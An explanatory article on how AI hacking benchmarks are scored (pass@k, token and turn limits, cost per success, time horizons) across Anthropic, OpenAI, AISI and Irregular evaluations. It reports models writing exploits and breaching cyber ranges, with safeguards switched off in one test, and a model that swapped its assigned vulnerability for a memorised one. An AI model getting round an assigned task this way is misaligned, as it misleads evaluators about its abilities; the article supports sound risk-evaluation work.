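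If both CTF figures are pass@12, as in the cards published a month later, they also only loosely constrain the single-run success rate. A pass@12 of 27% is consistent with any average single-run success rate from 2.6% to 27%. The rate is 2.6% if the model has the same chance of solving every challenge, and 27% if it always solves 27% of the challenges and never solves the rest. A pass@12 of 76% is consistent with any rate from 11% to 76%.

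The two ranges overlap, so the published numbers don't rule out that the newer model did worse in a typical run, though this is very unlikely. Publishing pass@1 from the same runs would have settled the question without further testing.

### Anthropic and the end of Cybench

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, covers web, cryptography, exploitation, reverse engineering and network challenges as well as Cybench. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, lists far fewer. The company's own results come from Cybench, a test based on the Firefox 147 browser, and CyberGym, in which an agent has to reproduce known vulnerabilities.

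The Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview cards also differ in which version of the model their scores describe by default. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots (versions saved during training), including some without safety training, and used the best results in its overall assessment. It warns that many of the dangerous-capability scores come from whichever snapshot did best. For Mythos Preview, the results come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on, unless the card states otherwise.

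Taking the best of several snapshots raises a score for much the same reason as taking the best of several runs. Even if five snapshots are equally good, one will get the highest score by luck. This is a cautious choice for a risk assessment, but it makes the score less useful for predicting how the released model will perform for customers.

Opus 4.6's score on Cybench shows how easily people can lose track of which metric a score uses. Secondary accounts agree that the score was nearly 100%, but disagree on whether it was pass@1 or pass@30. A pass@1 near 100% would mean that the model solves almost every challenge almost every time, whereas a model with only a 14% chance of solving each challenge in a single run would have a pass@30 of 99%.

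Once a model scores near 100% on a benchmark, a better model also can't score much higher. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public benchmark for writing exploits was hard enough to measure what the model could do. Anthropic instead had it look for unknown vulnerabilities in real software and write exploits for them. Cheng and colleagues consider this useful for showing what a model can do, but they wanted benchmarks that could measure it precisely.

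### One success rate, three scores

Suppose a model has a 15% chance of solving each challenge in a benchmark. Its score depends on the metric:

| Metric | Score |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | 15% |
| pass@12 | 86% |
| pass@30 | 99% |

One company could publish 15% and another 99% for models with exactly the same ability.

The gap is this wide only if the model is equally likely to solve each challenge, but real scores can also differ a lot. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, ran GPT-5.4 Thinking several times on 11 long attack scenarios. The average success rate was 11%, but OpenAI also reports that the model solved 5 of the 11 scenarios (45%).

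### What each metric is for

OpenAI uses different metrics because its tests answer different questions. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it follows for severe risks, has a "High" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. After studying past incidents, the company concluded that attacks on this scale need three skills, and it chose a test for each:

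| Skill | Test | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits | Professional CTFs | pass@12 from 16 runs |
| Carrying out a whole attack | Cyber Range | At least one success in 16 runs |
| Working consistently | CVE-Bench | pass@1 from 3 runs |

The CTF and Cyber Range metrics are generous because one success is evidence that the model has the skill. The CVE-Bench metric is much stricter. OpenAI's experts consider the benchmark's vulnerabilities fairly straightforward, so the metric measures whether the model finds them reliably. Reliability also matters because an attacker who needs many tries spends more and is easier to detect.

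This difference affected how OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex. The model had the best professional CTF score of any OpenAI model up to that time, but the company did not rate it High, citing a lack of consistency. OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes, if they keep happening, are incompatible with attacks on the scale it had in mind. Pass@12 alone would have provided little evidence about consistency.

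A generous metric is most useful for ruling out a danger. If a model fails a challenge in all 16 runs, it probably can't solve that challenge reliably under those settings. OpenAI used this kind of reasoning when it treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High. The model had met all of the company's warning thresholds, so OpenAI could no longer rule out the High level, although it was not certain the model had reached it.

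Even a low pass@12 offers only limited reassurance. OpenAI describes its results as lower bounds because a better scaffold, longer runs or further training might bring out more ability. It also warns that CTFs test isolated skills along a path prepared in advance. A real attacker has to plan a campaign, deal with messy networks and react to defenders.

Anthropic also uses a best-of-several metric to estimate how much damage an attacker might do. Its SCONE-bench tests in simulation whether models can steal money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues gave each model eight tries at 12 contracts and added up the most it took from each. Mythos Preview took about $35 million, against roughly $20 million for the next-best model. The total depends heavily on a few valuable contracts, so it can't be read as a solve rate.

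### ExploitBench: 300 turns and a nudge

Two harder benchmarks appeared in spring 2026, and both companies adopted them. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to write a working exploit for it.

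The benchmark gives partial credit by dividing the work into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Programs check each capability, mostly by comparing the vulnerable and repaired versions or by giving the exploit a challenge that it can't answer with a memorised value. No language model has to judge how far the agent got.

Each run has a limit of 300 turns, 20 times as many as in the original Cybench. In the Baseline variant, the agent receives no extra messages. In the Nudged variant, the scaffold sends messages warning the agent to finish when it is close to the limit and encouraging it to continue if it stops too early. Anthropic ran each model three times in each variant.

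The nudges address two problems seen in earlier evaluations, where agents ran out of turns before submitting an answer or gave up early. Two agents with the same 300-turn limit may use very different numbers of turns, and a nudge can reduce that difference. It also makes the score depend partly on the scaffold, so Baseline and Nudged scores should be kept separate.

Anthropic's headline result is that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities in at least one run of either variant, which gave it up to six chances at each. No other model that Anthropic tested achieved this in any run. The comparison is fair because all the models had the same scaffold, turn limit and number of runs. Anthropic ran the Claude models and gave the transcripts to ExploitBench's creators, who verified the results.

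OpenAI uses five runs instead of three. In July 2026, it counted the capabilities the model showed in any of the five runs on each vulnerability, divided that count by 16, and averaged the results over the 41 vulnerabilities. In September, it changed the rule so that a single run with full code execution earns all 16 points. If a model achieves full code execution on a vulnerability in one run but shows only 12 of the 16 capabilities across all five, it scores 75% on that vulnerability under the July rule and 100% under the September rule. OpenAI made this change to match the public leaderboard more closely, and also updated the software that runs the test. It reports that scores rose slightly overall.

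Under the new rule, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, so it must have achieved code execution at least once on all 41 vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had done so on 21 with more runs, so the number of runs can't explain Astra's lead.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, then recalled a different one from its training and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the evaluation with vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra also achieved code execution far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, using far fewer output tokens, so recall of old vulnerabilities does not explain all of the improvement.

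The turn limit can also change the measured gap between two models. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, with the standard 300 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's specialist security model, and used fewer tokens. The gap narrowed with 600 turns. A higher limit penalizes slower models less, so a ranking at 300 turns partly measures efficiency.

### The same benchmark with different limits

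ExploitGym is broader, covering hundreds of known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent has to run code on a target computer and retrieve a flag generated for that run, so a memorised flag is useless. A language model then judges whether the agent exploited the intended vulnerability.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published ExploitGym results, but with different settings:

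| | Anthropic, May 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 898 | 869 | 869 |
| Limit per run | 2 hours | 2 hours or 6 hours | A token limit, with no time limit |
| Leading model | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |

In Anthropic's report, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 vulnerabilities, or 17.5%. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4%, about 2.4 times as high. Astra may well be the stronger model at this task, but that ratio is not a reliable measure of its lead because the test conditions differed. Mythos Preview had to stop after two hours, while Astra had no time limit, which made its task easier. For its September test, OpenAI also used a newer version of the benchmark that keeps the agent offline and prevents it from installing software, which probably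 made the task harder.

OpenAI now measures the budget in tokens instead of hours, so slow servers no longer affect the score. It also plots success against output tokens instead of giving only a final score, so readers can compare two models at the same number of tokens if both ran under the same rules.

The judge has a large effect on the results. Mythos Preview captured flags 226 times and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 36 times, but only 157 and 15 of those captures used the intended vulnerability. Counting only these, Mythos Preview's lead grows from about 6 times to about 10 times. Either kind of success would be useful to an attacker, but only the stricter count measures whether the agent can exploit the vulnerability it was given.

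### OpenAI's practice in autumn 2026

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI retired both its CTF set and CVE-Bench as saturated. It rated the model "Critical", the level above High, based on newer benchmarks, outside tests and supervised attempts to break into real software. In one attempt, Astra used up to 64 helper agents and produced a working exploit for a hardened browser after 29 hours. Experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the exploit to the official version in another 12 hours.

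A result like this depends on a budget that no ordinary CTF run allows, and it is a single example without a success rate. It shows that the model can do something at least once, which is what OpenAI's Critical level concerns, but it gives no basis for comparing Astra with another model.

The card's SRE-Bench results are more helpful for comparisons. This reverse engineering benchmark has 262 compiled programs made from 19 privately written ones, which limits contamination. A program counts as solved only if the agent meets all six objectives for it. OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4, and for pass@4 it adds up the tokens from all four runs, so the count reflects the extra attempts. At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, with Astra using about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol.

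SRE-Bench is nearly saturated at pass@4, where a score of 99.2% leaves only two programs unsolved. Pass@1 will stay informative for longer, because a model can still become more reliable after it has solved nearly every program at least once.

OpenAI still uses CTF-style challenges in its tests. Sandbox Bench, a new internal benchmark, has 22 challenges based on software similar to what the company uses in its own systems. The agent gets the source code and an isolated copy of the software, and has to recover a protected flag. The software's developers knew about only one of the vulnerabilities, so the agent can't look up a published solution to the others. Astra captured 10 of the 22 flags. The card doesn't give the number of runs or the limit on each run.

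GPT-5.6 Sol captured only one flag, or 4.5%. Two months earlier, it had scored 96.7% on OpenAI's previous set of CTF challenges.

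## The UK AI Security Institute and Irregular raise the limits

OpenAI's system cards give no limit for its CTF runs, so readers can't tell whether longer runs would have raised the scores. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, the security company that tests models for OpenAI, published an experiment on how much the limit matters. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Until late 2025, evaluators had good reason to keep limits low, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, and extra turns mostly added cost.

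### Fifty million tokens or a thousand turns

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private challenges. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, 20 times the limit in its earlier study of 71 challenges. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, compared with 15 in the original Cybench experiment.

AISI also used compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary, and Irregular did something similar. Without compaction, many agents could not have reached the new limit. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the model reprocesses the whole conversation every time. A context window of 200,000 tokens is full after 200 turns, when the model has processed only about 20 million tokens. If the scaffold instead cuts the conversation to a 10,000-token summary whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens, the run can continue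 for about 720 turns before the model has processed 50 million tokens.

Compaction also lets an agent take more turns within the same token limit, because the model has less to reread each turn. With an unlimited context window and no compaction, the same 50 million tokens would last only about 315 turns. Two evaluations with the same token limit can therefore allow an agent very different numbers of turns if only one uses compaction. But the summary may leave out a detail that the agent needs later.

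The higher limits raised success rates for older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points.

Growth of this kind soon requires very large token budgets. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the budget doubles. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per run.

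Individual runs were still fairly cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averaged less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, although a few hard challenges came close to $100. At $10 per run, five runs on each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550 per model.

AISI states several limitations. The results cover only cyber tasks, and work by METR, a research non-profit, suggests that the gains may not continue for all software engineering tasks. The experiment can't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model, though newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold. The runs were enough to show that larger budgets help, but too few to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data.

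### The cumulative success curve

In June 2026, a team at AISI published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which studied the same question with more models and more kinds of task, testing 12 models on seven benchmarks. Inference compute is the computing a model does while it works on a task, rather than during training.

One of the benchmarks was a set of 71 CTF challenges. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, attempted each challenge five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The agent learned whether it had completed the challenge but got no hints about partial progress. McFadyen and colleagues took these results from AISI's earlier evaluations and ran the five non-cyber benchmarks themselves.

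They present the results as a cumulative success curve, which gives the success rate at every token limit up to the maximum. For run i, let sᵢ be 1 if the agent captured the flag and 0 if it did not, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it had used when it succeeded. The run's score at a limit of t tokens is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

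Suppose an agent has five runs at a challenge. It captures the flag after 2 million tokens in one run, 8 million in another and 30 million in a third, and fails in the other two. The curve is at 20% for a limit of 2.5 million tokens, 40% for 10 million and 60% for 50 million. Each value is the pass@1 that the evaluator would have reported with that limit, provided the agent would have behaved the same way. The curve never falls, because a run solved within one limit is also solved within every higher limit.

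To test whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate y at the maximum limit, or cap, with the rate at half of it:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.3, converts the gain from the last doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If g is less than 1 percentage point, they count the curve as having plateaued. On the CTF challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

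The threshold for counting a model as still improving corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 percentage points between 25 million and 50 million tokens. Each model had 355 runs, so two successes in that range are enough. The test therefore gives good evidence that 50 million tokens is not a ceiling for these models, but it doesn't show how much more they could achieve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that the latest models scored higher still with budgets above 100 million tokens.

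There is stronger evidence that newer models gain more from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rose once the model had solved more than 5% of the challenges. Kendall's tau between these slopes and the models' release dates was 0.944, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Newer models therefore almost always had steeper curves.

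Longer tasks also need more tokens. For each task, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens. An agent typically needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest challenges first, and raising it gives agents a chance to solve more of them.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

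A newer model can score higher because it solves new challenges, because it solves familiar ones more often, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes before the limit. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They measured each one separately and fitted a trend across the models. For the CTF challenges, at average difficulty, the trend lines give these changes between the oldest model, OpenAI's o3, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview:

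| Component | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of challenges solved in at least two of five runs | Up 49 percentage points |
| Reliability | Share of runs that succeed, on challenges within the model's reach | Up 22 percentage points |
| Efficiency | Output tokens per solution, on challenges within the model's reach | Down 75% |

Reach and reliability improved more on harder challenges, while token use fell more on easier ones. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress across all the benchmarks came mainly from reach and reliability, because efficiency improved less consistently. But efficiency improved a great deal on CTFs, more than on any other benchmark in the study.

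The efficiency figure could be misleading because newer models solve harder challenges, which may need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 27 challenges that every model could solve, and the fitted saving was still about 60%.

Requiring two successes keeps a single lucky run from counting as reach, but it can also exclude challenges that a model is able to solve some of the time. A model with a 20% chance of solving a challenge has only a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs. Reliability also can't fall below 40% on any challenge that counts, because the minimum is two successes out of five.

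AISI also found a pattern that the averages hide, which is that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Findings from the non-cyber benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues also tested repeated submissions, feedback, and the choice between one long run and several short ones. These results come from six models on five non-CTF benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields).

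The agent could submit answers repeatedly in both conditions. In one it never learned whether they were right, while in the other it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, given a partial score. The second and third columns below show how many percentage points later submissions added to the first submission's success rate. The last two columns compare one long run with ten shorter runs that use the same number of tokens in total.

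| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |

Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark. Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The scoring without feedback is generous, because a run counts as solved if any of its answers was right, even though the agent didn't know which one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. A CTF run that ends at the first correct flag avoids this problem.

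Splitting the tokens among ten runs helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent answers questions without a computer to work on. On the other three benchmarks, the gain was small and appeared only near the maximum budget. On TerminalBench, ten short runs overtook one long run between 5 million and 10 million total tokens. Below that total, each short run probably ended before the agent had made enough progress.

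CTFs are more like TerminalBench than an exam, because the agent builds up files and knowledge of a system as it works. CTF results might well follow the same pattern as TerminalBench, but McFadyen and colleagues didn't test this. Newer models also tended to gain less from splitting the budget into several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though the test had only 12 problems.

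### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a second metric alongside success rate, expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. In one example, a model solved a cryptography challenge in only 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81 on average, so the expected cost per success was about $224. Irregular argues that many attackers could afford this, and that evaluators should treat such a challenge as practically solved.

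AISI and Irregular expected cost per success to fall and then rise as the limit increases, and their results on difficult challenges followed this pattern. To see why, suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on a hard challenge. Given enough money, five of the runs would succeed, after spending $2, $3, $4, $4 and $12. The other five would never succeed.

| Limit per run | Successful runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
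|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | $10 | – |
| $2 | 1 | $20 | $20.00 |
| $4 | 4 | $37 | $9.25 |
| $8 | 4 | $61 | $15.25 |
| $16 | 5 | $105 | $21.00 |

With a limit of $1, every run stops before it can succeed. Raising the limit to $4 adds successes faster than it adds cost. Beyond $4, most of the extra money goes to runs that will never succeed. Getting the fifth success costs $68 more than stopping at $4.

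AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point of this curve when choosing a limit. That makes sense for estimating the cheapest way to get a success, but it can understate what a model can do. In the example, the lowest point is at $4, where the success rate is 40%, while a $16 limit raises the rate to 50%.

The limit can also greatly inflate the cost per success. In Irregular's other example, which involved moving through a network, 4.16% of runs succeeded and the cost per success was $965. Successful runs cost only $7.15 on average, so nearly all of the $965 went to failed runs, some of which may have run to the limit of 1,000 turns. If every successful run cost $10 or less, a limit of $10 per run would have cut the cost per success to $240 or less.

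The Cybench results for DeepSeek v4 Flash show a similar rise. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 helped the model solve more challenges, but by Irregular's definition it also raised the cost per success from about $0.34 to $0.48. Kassianik and colleagues report figures three times as high for the same runs, $1.03 and $1.45, because they divide the cost of all three runs per challenge by the average number of challenges solved in one pass. Costs per success are therefore comparable between studies only if the studies count successes the same way.

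Cost per success is undefined when a model never succeeds. Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since failing after $10,000 means much more than failing after $2. Because prices change, Irregular also suggests reporting token counts.

### When a higher limit is worth the money

The case for high limits is strongest when evaluators want to know whether a model could be dangerous. An agent that fails with 2.5 million tokens may lack the skill, or may have needed more tokens. A well-funded attacker could pay for the longer run. AISI warns that evaluations with low limits could miss a model's ability to cross a risk threshold.

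High limits are harder to justify as a general rule. A government institute can afford a few thousand dollars per model, but many university groups would struggle to pay that for every model and scaffold they compare. There is also no obvious point at which to stop raising the limit. A common approach is to raise it until the score plateaus, but as METR (2026) points out, the plateau score is not well defined if the curve never levels off.

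A long CTF run can also be unrealistic, because nobody responds while the agent uses 50 million tokens attacking a practice server. Irregular distinguishes attackers who try many targets and can tolerate failure from those who have few chances against one important target. Cost matters most to the first group, while a high chance of success in a few attempts may matter more to the second. McFadyen and colleagues also see value in the low end of the curve, which indicates what attackers with little money could do.

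Extra compute helps on some benchmarks much more than on others. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens on HealthBench added only 0.3 points, as did going from 16 million to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Larger limits added about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, though the gains varied widely between models. AISI thinks compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Agents can usually do this in CTFs, but may not be able to in other security work. In the log investigations by Kassianik and colleagues, for instance, doubling DeepSeek's spending limit made almost no difference.

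The size of the gain also depends on the starting token budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues report a gain of only 1.3 points on TerminalBench, which can be consistent with AISI's result because they start from 7.3 million tokens, the upper end of the usual range.

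Many published results omit the limits needed for such comparisons. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources on the seven benchmarks and found that 69% did not state a token limit and 93% did not state a turn limit.

### From single challenges to cyber ranges

Higher limits can't keep a set of challenges useful once models solve nearly all of it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the institute's six longest challenges in every run, even with only 2.5 million tokens. By the time Irregular published *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, some recent models had mostly saturated its existing tasks, including those it rated as hard, and it was moving to longer attack scenarios.

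Another reason AISI looked beyond CTFs is that even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, as it explains in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI also acknowledges this limitation. AISI therefore relies more on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. Its first corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI's estimates of how long a human expert would need run from 14 to 20 hours.

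The budget matters on ranges too. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. Newer models also got further with the same budget. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs with up to 100 million tokens each. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 runs. But the range had no active defenders and did not penalise the agent for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI expected that ranges like this would soon fail to distinguish between the best models, so it began building ones with stronger defences.

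On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range, a hardened company network with no planted weakness, in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further caveats from AISI's technical report: the network was small and had no cloud services, nobody responded to the attack, the goal was narrow, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

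## Time horizons under a fixed 2.5-million-token limit

AISI raised its limits to 50 million tokens and beyond to see what models could do, but kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run to track how quickly they improve. It expresses this progress as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes. METR introduced the method in 2025 for software engineering, and several groups have since applied it to hacking.

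### From solved challenges to a time horizon

The calculation starts with the time a human expert needs for each task. AISI measured this time for over a third of the tasks in its suite and used expert estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve relating success rate to human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate, which is 80% in AISI's main results.

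Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the curve that METR originally used. If p is a model's chance of solving tasks that take an expert t minutes, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Each model has its own fitted α and β. A higher α raises the whole curve, and a higher β makes success fall faster as tasks get longer. If β is about 0.69, the odds halve whenever the human time doubles.

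AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. If its odds of success halved with each doubling of human time, the curve would look like this:

| Human time | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

With this slope, the same model has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate. It is also an average over tasks like those in the suite. AISI points out that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and that they easily complete others that people find hard.

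### Why AISI kept the limit low

AISI gives two reasons for the low limit. A fixed limit makes results comparable over time, and without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

The second reason is that without a low limit, a model may solve too many tasks for its horizon to be measured. In May 2026, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours. If a model solves nearly everything, including that task, its curve never falls to 80% within the suite. The horizon must then be longer than 12 hours, but the data can't show how much longer. A low limit causes enough failures on long tasks to bring the curve down to 80% within the suite.

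However, the horizon describes a model working with a small token budget and a simple scaffold. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do.

Even with the limit, the tasks became too easy for some models. Within the limit, Claude Mythos Preview never failed on the six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 fell short on only one of them, which it always solved when AISI removed the limit. The upper error bars on both models' horizons were therefore very wide. METR had the same problem with its software tasks that spring. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours, and Mythos Preview was the first model to pass that point.

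### From eight months to 4.7

AISI estimates the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each time. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months at both the 50% and 80% success rates. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. These rates correspond to yearly growth by factors of about 2.8 and 5.9, respectively.

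Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Two results give the February estimate some support. With any single model left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over a similar period.

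Other evidence suggests that Mythos Preview's jump was not limited to AISI's suite. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on that index.

### The same models with 50 million tokens

In mid-2026, AISI recalculated the horizons at different token limits, counting only the flags captured within each limit.

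| Estimate | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of one recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| 80% horizon at the frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher token limit. If the slope measures doublings per month, a time horizon that doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit would double about every 2.9 months at the higher one.

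The trend gets steeper because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 10 minutes at the low limit and 25 minutes at the high one, and a model released a year later has horizons of 40 minutes and 4 hours. At the low limit, the horizon grew fourfold, doubling every 6 months. At the high limit, it grew nearly tenfold, doubling every 3.7 months. If the extra tokens had lengthened both models' horizons by the same factor, the doubling time would have stayed the same.

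The 14-hour estimate needs some caution because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate extrapolates the fitted curve beyond the data. AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values and can produce a finite horizon even when a model rarely fails.

The 2-hour estimate also looks low compared with the 8-to-12-hour tasks that Mythos Preview solved every time with 2.5 million tokens. The estimate is probably a point on the fitted trend, which Mythos Preview had already exceeded. The change from 40 minutes to 4 hours is easier to interpret, because both figures come from the same model and fall within the range of task lengths.

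### Longer tasks need more tokens

A token limit lowers the horizon mainly by stopping agents on long tasks. AISI compared human times with the cheapest successful runs on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship was roughly a power law,

tokens = c × tᵇ

where c is a constant and b was between 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

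For illustration, suppose that the cheapest solution to a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens:

| Human time | Tokens if b = 1.0 | Tokens if b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.25 million | 0.38 million |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million |
| 4 hours | 4 million | 2.6 million |
| 12 hours | 12 million | 5.7 million |

A limit of 2.5 million tokens is enough for the two shorter tasks but too low for the two longer ones, even for an agent with the skill to solve them. Similarly, no model completed AISI's range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

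*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports similar results in mathematics. It compares the tokens that models generate per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers. A power law often fitted well, and for most models the exponent was below 1, so token use rose proportionally more slowly than human time. The analysis covered only problems that a model solved fairly reliably.

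Lack of tokens can't be the only reason agents fail on long tasks. If it were, a limit 20 times higher would let them solve tasks at least 20 times longer, since b is at most 1. AISI's horizons became only six or seven times longer.

The number of tokens a task needs also changes as models improve. Mythos Preview solved 8-to-12-hour tasks within 2.5 million tokens, which would be impossible under the assumptions of the example above. Part of the growth in a capped horizon can therefore come from the efficiency gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured.

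### How good are the human times?

If AISI had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be correct. Errors that affect only the longest tasks are more serious because they distort the newest models' horizons much more than the older models', which changes the doubling time.

AISI's data are weakest for those long tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. A different six might have been much easier or harder for models. AISI's cyber ranges take longer, but AISI had only two in May and did not use them to estimate horizons.

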